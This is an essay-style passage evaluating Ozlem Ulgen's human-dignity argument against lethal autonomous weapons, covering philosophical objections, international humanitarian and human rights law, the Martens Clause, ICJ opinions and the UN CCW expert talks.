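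Lin calls it a category mistake to hold a weapon to a standard that presupposes a capacity for moral respect, which machines lack. Nobody demands that a bullet or a guided missile show consideration before it strikes, and armies do not demand it of dogs. Soldiers usually don't meet the standard either. They rarely think about the moral worth of the person they are shooting at, and some act out of hatred.

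Ulgen cannot reply that the weapon itself disrespects the gunner, because she denies that machines are moral agents. If the weapon is a tool, it can no more disrespect someone than a bullet can. But the people who use a tool can, as one of Lin's own examples shows. In 2006 German judges struck down a law that allowed the military to shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because it treated the passengers as if they were part of the aircraft and settled their deaths in advance for the chance of saving more people. The law violated dignity because of how its makers treated the passengers, even though human pilots would have fired the missiles. The case shows that a decision made beforehand about a whole class of people can be disrespectful, though it does not show that killing the gunner is wrong, because the passengers were innocent.

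Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn also attribute the wrong to people. In a passage that Pop quotes, they accept that machines sometimes kill by accident but say that programming one to kill a human being treats a rational being as "merely an object". This explains why a virus does not violate its victims' dignity, since nobody is treating them as objects, but not why programming a weapon is worse than aiming one.

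Bernhard Koch (2024), in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, suggests that whoever kills a human being should at least be aware of doing so. The soldier and the pilot have this awareness, but the autonomous weapon does not. However, the commander knows that the weapon will kill people, so she meets Koch's condition if she is the one who kills the gunner. Koch replies that the technology is designed to bypass recognition of the victim at the moment of death. He admits that his argument rests on an intuition and is probably shaky.

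A clearer difference is that the soldier and the pilot each decide to kill a particular man, while the commander decides only to kill whoever fits a description. Leveringhaus doubts that this matters. When an artillery operator fires a mortar shell at enemy positions, he does not choose which soldiers die, and nobody may ever know why one died and another lived. Yet people don't usually say that mortars violate dignity. Leveringhaus concludes that either all such killing threatens dignity, which favours pacifism, or none of it does.

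Ulgen has a better reply in the last row of the table. Suppose the gunner has put down his weapon and fallen asleep. He may still be a lawful target, but the soldier could capture him instead, and the pilot could decide not to fire. Once the commander has activated the autonomous weapon, nobody can do either. The mortar crew cannot recall a shell, but the shell lands within moments of their decision, whereas the autonomous weapon may search for hours while circumstances change. Ulgen's remark that people, unlike robots, can pull back at the last minute is strongest here. Heyns makes the same point from the victim's side in a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), where he says that the target has no avenue, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

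Leveringhaus defends a version of this argument that does not appeal to dignity. He thinks pity and mercy make it desirable to spare an enemy combatant, even though the combatant has no moral claim to be spared. Saving enough lives could therefore justify giving up the chance of mercy. To show that losing this chance violates dignity, Ulgen would have to argue that the gunner is *owed* a judgement, at the time of the attack, about whether killing him is still necessary. Her account of persons as beings who give and weigh reasons could support such a claim, but she does not spell it out.

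Lin's point about soldiers who never reflect also challenges the claim. A soldier who hates the gunner will not consider sparing him, and it is hard to see how he shows the gunner more respect than a machine would. Renic and Schwarz reply that humans constantly fall short of the standard but autonomous weapons lack the capacity to meet it. They argue that the violation lies in how the system selects its target, by reducing a person to data and matching patterns, rather than in what the missile does to the body. This is a good answer to the objection that a drone may carry the same missile. But they concede that the American drone programme shared some of these faults, and cite an intelligence source who said that analysts came to call a target a "selector" instead of using his name. A pilot who works through a list of selectors may be closer to the autonomous weapon than it appears in the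 table.

Using autonomous weapons may also wrong the people who deploy them. Sharkey reports Heyns's view that these people lose the opportunity to act as moral persons, which compromises their dignity. Kant's formula covers humanity in oneself as well as in others, so Ulgen could adopt this argument. But it is hard to reconcile with her hierarchy, in which replacing a soldier with a machine elevates the soldier's dignity.

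### When the alternative is worse

Even if only autonomous weapons lack last-moment judgement, Kahn's standard also requires that this lack *always* rule them out. Kahn tests this with an officer who is fighting a just war and must capture a position. The only soldiers available will probably attack civilians, but the officer could instead use highly advanced autonomous weapons that reliably tell combatants from civilians. Kahn thinks dignity permits the officer to use the weapons. If capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians, he thinks dignity requires the officer to use them. In a last case, disciplined soldiers are available, but the weapons would be more accurate still. Kahn again concludes that the officer should use the weapons unless something else counts against them.

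Kahn grants for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons express contempt for the enemy soldiers they kill. But he distinguishes basic dignity, which torture and enslavement violate, from non-basic dignity, and holds that protecting basic dignity comes first. He argues that failing to protect civilians probably violates basic dignity, while expressing contempt for combatants does not. He offers little support for this ranking and says he puts it forward rather dogmatically. He also acknowledged in 2022 that weapons as accurate as those in his examples did not exist.

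Ulgen would reject the ranking because she holds that dignity has no levels to trade against each other. Kahn's cases are still difficult for her, because the officer faces objective ends on both sides, and her third premise only requires relative ends, such as money or convenience, to give way to objective ones. A Kantian could answer that the officer must not treat anyone as a disposable object, even to stop others from doing worse, and so must use neither the soldiers nor the weapons. In the second case, the officer would then be abandoning the civilians to their attackers. Ulgen must either accept that outcome or allow that some violations of dignity are worse than others.

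## Dignity in the law and negotiations on autonomous weapons

Ulgen argues that dignity is a legal value as well as a moral one, citing human rights treaties, two national constitutions, a clause in the law of war and the language of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). These sources give dignity legal weight, but none of them prohibits a weapon. If the law did protect dignity in a way that ruled out autonomous weapons, she would not have to settle every philosophical dispute about dignity.

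### Human rights treaties and constitutions

In her 2022 chapter, Ulgen begins with the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under Article 1, all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, and have reason and conscience. She takes this to be Kant's idea of dignity. The reference to reason fits Kant, but she also finds ideas of human worth in Christianity, Islam, Hinduism, Confucianism and the African tradition of ubuntu. People from any of these traditions could accept Article 1 for their own reasons. So although the Declaration is good evidence that people widely believe in human dignity, it is weak evidence that they agree with Kant about what dignity forbids.

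The Declaration is not a treaty, but two covenants of 1966 turned much of it into binding law. One requires states to treat prisoners with humanity and respect for their dignity, and the other connects dignity with education. Neither covenant mentions weapons. The right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life is more relevant, and it still applies in war. But as Ulgen (2016) explains in *“World Community Interest” Approach to Interim Measures on “Robot Weapons”*, the ICJ held in 1996 that international humanitarian law determines which killings in war are arbitrary. That law normally allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, so it is hard to derive a ban from the right to life alone. If police used an autonomous weapon in peacetime, human rights law would apply directly, and the dignity argument would have a firmer legal basis than on the battlefield.

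Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, makes human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authorities to respect and protect it. Parliament cannot remove this duty by amendment. Theodor Heuss, who took part in the drafting, called the article a "non-interpreted thesis", and Ulgen describes how judges have since interpreted it. They have derived from it a right to a minimum standard of living that includes some participation in social and political life, and have held that people keep their dignity whatever their achievements or wrongdoing.

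One of the judgments Ulgen cites for this last point is the 2006 ruling on hijacked airliners. It comes closer than her other constitutional sources to limiting lethal force, but it gives little support to her case about soldiers. The court objected to killing the passengers and crew, but held that shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers on board would respect the attackers' dignity, because it would hold them responsible for what they had chosen to do. Soldiers are not hijackers, and conscripts did not choose to fight, but the ruling does not support the idea that killing someone to prevent harm to others always violates their dignity.

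South Africa's 1996 constitution makes dignity both a founding value and a right that people can enforce in court. Judges have used it to protect family life, extend state benefits to some non-citizens and require the government to spend money on housing. Judges in South Africa and Germany have drawn definite duties from dignity, which partly answers critics who find the concept too vague. But each constitution binds only its own state. Most of these rulings concern what a government owes people under its authority, and they don't settle how an army may kill an enemy.

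### The Martens Clause and the International Court of Justice

The Martens Clause first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contains a modern version. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants where no specific rule applies. Ulgen treats the clause as a legal expression of human dignity. It suits her argument because it covers combatants and humanitarian law has no specific rules on autonomous weapons.

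However, lawyers disagree about what the clause does. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on these weapons, acknowledges that some experts regard it as a restatement of customary law, others as an independent source of law, and others as a guide to interpretation. If it only restates customary law, Ulgen has to show that a customary ban exists. That takes both general state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief of states that the law requires the practice. If the clause is a guide to interpretation, it can strengthen existing rules but not add a new one. It could prohibit an otherwise lawful weapon only as an independent source of law, and Ulgen would still need her philosophical argument to show that the principles of humanity exclude that weapon.

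Human Rights Watch claims, more modestly, that the clause at least gives states a moral standard for evaluating new weapons. This claim is easier to defend, and it leaves the decision to states.

The evidence of public conscience was also limited when Ulgen wrote. She saw an emerging *opinio juris* in favour of a ban and counted 19 states that supported one by July 2017. Only 16 of these were among the 124 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Most parties agreed that the weapons raised ethical and legal questions, but a state can agree with that without believing the weapons are already illegal.

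The title of Ulgen's article on dignity includes the phrase "elementary considerations of humanity", which goes back to a 1949 case in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the court used the phrase to explain why fundamental rules of humanitarian law bind every state. It also regarded the Martens Clause as an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology.

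Even so, the court concluded only that the use of nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law. It could not decide whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, in which a state's survival was at stake. Three dissenting judges thought using nuclear weapons would always be illegal. Ulgen sides with them and calls the majority's indecision a significant shortcoming. But the opinion is a bad precedent for her, because if these principles did not produce a complete ban on nuclear weapons, they are unlikely to produce one on a machine that shoots a single soldier with a rifle.

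Ulgen also proposes a faster route through the ICJ. In 1973, while a case was pending, the court ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australia and New Zealand. She suggests that Pakistan could rely on a 1959 friendship treaty to seek a similar order against American drone strikes. New Zealand had also appealed to the interests of the world community, but the court based its order on territorial rights, so Pakistan's best argument would probably concern its territory too. But human pilots control the drones, so an order against the strikes would not settle whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

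States that want to ban autonomous weapons could follow the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibited those weapons before any army had deployed them. Dignity could be a reason for adopting a similar protocol. But states would have to agree on it, because the sources Ulgen cites do not already contain a ban.

### The problem of proportionality

Ulgen's reliance on humanitarian law causes another difficulty. Suppose a commander plans to bomb an ammunition store and expects the blast to kill two civilians in a nearby farmhouse. The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I prohibits the attack if the civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Otherwise, this rule allows the commander to go ahead, knowing that they will probably die.

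In a 2017 article, Ulgen objects to the "utilitarian calculus" she sees in the proportionality rule, but she also criticises robots for lacking the discretion that the rule requires.

Five years later, Ulgen (2022) gave a different account of the rule in *The Cosmopolitan "No-Harm" Duty in Warfare*, arguing that humanitarian law contains a duty not to harm that is much older than utilitarianism. She takes the idea of this duty from environmental law, under which a state must not let activities on its territory seriously damage another state. She finds similar restraints on warfare in Cicero, medieval Jewish and Islamic law, Hindu texts and Confucian thought. On this account, proportionality exists to limit harm to civilians. Commanders must refrain from an attack that would cause excessive harm, and a war crimes tribunal has held that judges should interpret commanders' discretion to attack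 as narrowly as possible.

Ulgen now attributes the utilitarianism to armies. She traces it to the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War, which claimed that vigorous wars are better for humanity because they are short. She sees the same thinking today when states count the safety of their own soldiers as a military advantage, or presume that a commander's judgement is right.

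This reply is partly right. A utilitarian could approve of deliberately killing civilians if it ended a war sooner and saved more lives, but humanitarian law forbids such attacks whatever the benefit. The proportionality rule adds a further limit on top of that prohibition, so it would be wrong to call the law as a whole utilitarian.

But the reply does not cover the two people in the farmhouse, because a ban on excessive harm still permits harm that is not excessive. Ulgen does not explain how this fits with a duty not to harm, or with a dignity that nothing can outweigh. A Kantian could say that the commander, like the bomber of the munitions factory in Leveringhaus's comparison, does not use the two people as a means, and that he could respect them as ends by taking every feasible precaution to spare them. Ulgen does not make this argument, and her article cites no work by Kant. The argument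 would in any case apply equally to a commander who sent an autonomous weapon to destroy the store.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is more useful to Ulgen. It applies when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Once an autonomous weapon is searching on its own, nobody may be able to notice either. The duty gives legal support to her point that people can pull back at the last minute, and it doesn't require any theory of dignity.

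However, the law generally allows an army to kill an enemy soldier who is asleep, although it protects civilians and soldiers who have surrendered. The duty therefore does not cover the sleeping soldier, whose dignity is hardest to protect. An army might also satisfy the duty by keeping missions short, choosing areas without civilians and maintaining a link that lets an operator stop the weapon. These rules support strict conditions on use more clearly than they support a complete ban.

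### Ulgen's part in the debates

CCW states held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014, and in December 2016 they agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2018 Ulgen submitted a paper, "Definition and Regulation of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems). Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that keeps an archive of the talks, lists it alongside papers from the United States, Russia, China and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Definitions were a pressing question at the time, and the group spent the first two days of its April session on how to characterise the weapons, according to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018).

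The scope of the talks matters to Ulgen because her definition of autonomous weapons includes remotely controlled drones. In 2016 the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands insisted that the talks cover only "emerging technologies", and the final mandate adopted this phrase. Ulgen objects that the phrase may exclude drones already in use and gives each state too much freedom to classify its own weapons. The second objection is reasonable whether or not the talks should cover drones. But including drones would give states that already rely on them another reason to resist a ban.

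Ulgen's University of Nottingham profile credits her with helping to shape the GGE's 2019 Guiding Principles. The archive confirms that she took part, but not how much influence she had. One principle resembles her work. In 2017 she argued that responsibility for applying moral rules stays with people, and the following year the group declared that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", as quoted in Scoop's *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN* (2019). Because others were making similar arguments, the resemblance is consistent with the university's claim but does not prove it. In its 2018 paper, for example, the ICRC asked whether ethics provides a basis for human control.

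Ulgen also gave evidence to the House of Lords in April 2023 and has worked on standards for AI. Her standards work is in some tension with her 2022 chapter, in which she complains that regulators produce overlapping and competing rules that ordinary people cannot understand. Her examples include guidelines from the IEEE, an engineers' association. Standards do reach designers, whom she holds responsible for what their machines do, but a voluntary standard cannot stop an army that chooses to ignore it.

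### Should dignity come first?

Opponents of autonomous weapons disagree about how heavily to rely on dignity. In a paper published online in 2018, Sharkey cites Ulgen among those who argue that the weapons offend human dignity. She accepts that they do so in several ways, but she finds the concept ambiguous and points out that other weapons and technologies compromise dignity too. She therefore recommends combining dignity with other objections, such as the difficulty of complying with humanitarian law and the danger that the weapons will make war more likely.

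Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to put dignity first. They observe that the principle of distinction, which requires armies to tell civilians from combatants, worked well in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. An ordinary landmine explodes under whoever steps on it and will never be able to tell them apart. Autonomous weapons can get better at this, so the same argument against them might not last.

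This is a good reason not to rely on distinction alone, but a weaker one for putting dignity first, because a lasting argument can still be unclear. Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, also describes dignity as contested and hard to apply. And if dignity counts equally against drones or artillery, as Pop and other critics suggest, campaigners who rely on it will have trouble explaining why only autonomous weapons should be illegal.

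Sharkey's approach also has a weakness, because the objections she combines do not all support the same policy. A state that worries only about accuracy could accept a testing requirement and then use any weapon that passed, while one that worries about dignity would still object to the most accurate weapon. Campaigners can use both arguments together, but they should make clear that the dignity argument is the one that supports a permanent ban.

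In practice, Ulgen does much of what Sharkey recommends. She presents dignity as the fundamental objection, but she also argues that the technology cannot comply with humanitarian law and that it makes conflict more likely. If engineers made it comply with the law, only part of her case would fail. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025) re-examines the arguments for and against dignity as a reason for prohibition. It discusses dignity in connection with human rights law, where dignity has a clearer place than in the rules on attacking enemy soldiers.

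### Dignity in the UN talks

At the 2016 conference that created the GGE, Ecuador, Panama, Costa Rica and Guatemala objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity, humanity or the Martens Clause, according to Ulgen. Some states later used the dignity argument in the group, Pop notes in her post on the ICRC blog. In March 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group that machines with the power to kill without human involvement were "morally repugnant" and that international law should prohibit them, Scoop reports.

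Other states had different priorities. Japan and South Korea did not want the talks to hold back civilian technology, and Russia thought formal discussions were premature without a clear definition. Several governments described the CCW's purpose as balancing military necessity with humanitarian concerns, which is the kind of weighing Ulgen's Kantian argument is meant to avoid.

In 2017 Ulgen described the CCW talks as "a process for universalisation of rules" that might regulate or ban autonomous weapons. This is partly right, because governments with opposed interests explain their positions to one another, which is close to her requirement that moral rules be public and shareable. But the CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a rule for purely selfish reasons. An army might also accept human control because it distrusts the software, without considering the dignity of its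 enemies.

Kant's universal-law test would not obviously lead to a ban either. A government that wants autonomous weapons for itself but not for its rivals fails the test, because it makes an exception of itself. It is harder to fault a government that would let every army have them, since a world in which all armies use such weapons to protect their soldiers is conceivable, and some leaders might be willing to live in it. To reject that policy, Ulgen would have to rely on the humanity version of the categorical imperative, and therefore on her disputed claim that the weapons treat people as objects.

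If using autonomous weapons is wrong, it is wrong even if no treaty bans them or a treaty allows them. But whether a rule is legally binding matters a great deal to Ulgen's legal project, because a state can ignore a voluntary text without breaking the law.

In the 2019 Guiding Principles, states agreed on human responsibility without endorsing Ulgen's reason for it. The introduction refers to "relevant ethical perspectives" as a guide for the group's work, but none of the eleven principles mentions dignity. They concentrate on humanitarian law, accountability and the human chain of command. A similar new agreement could require human control over attacks, which would meet much of Ulgen's practical demand without committing states to her view that an accurate and lawful autonomous weapon still wrongs the soldier it kills.
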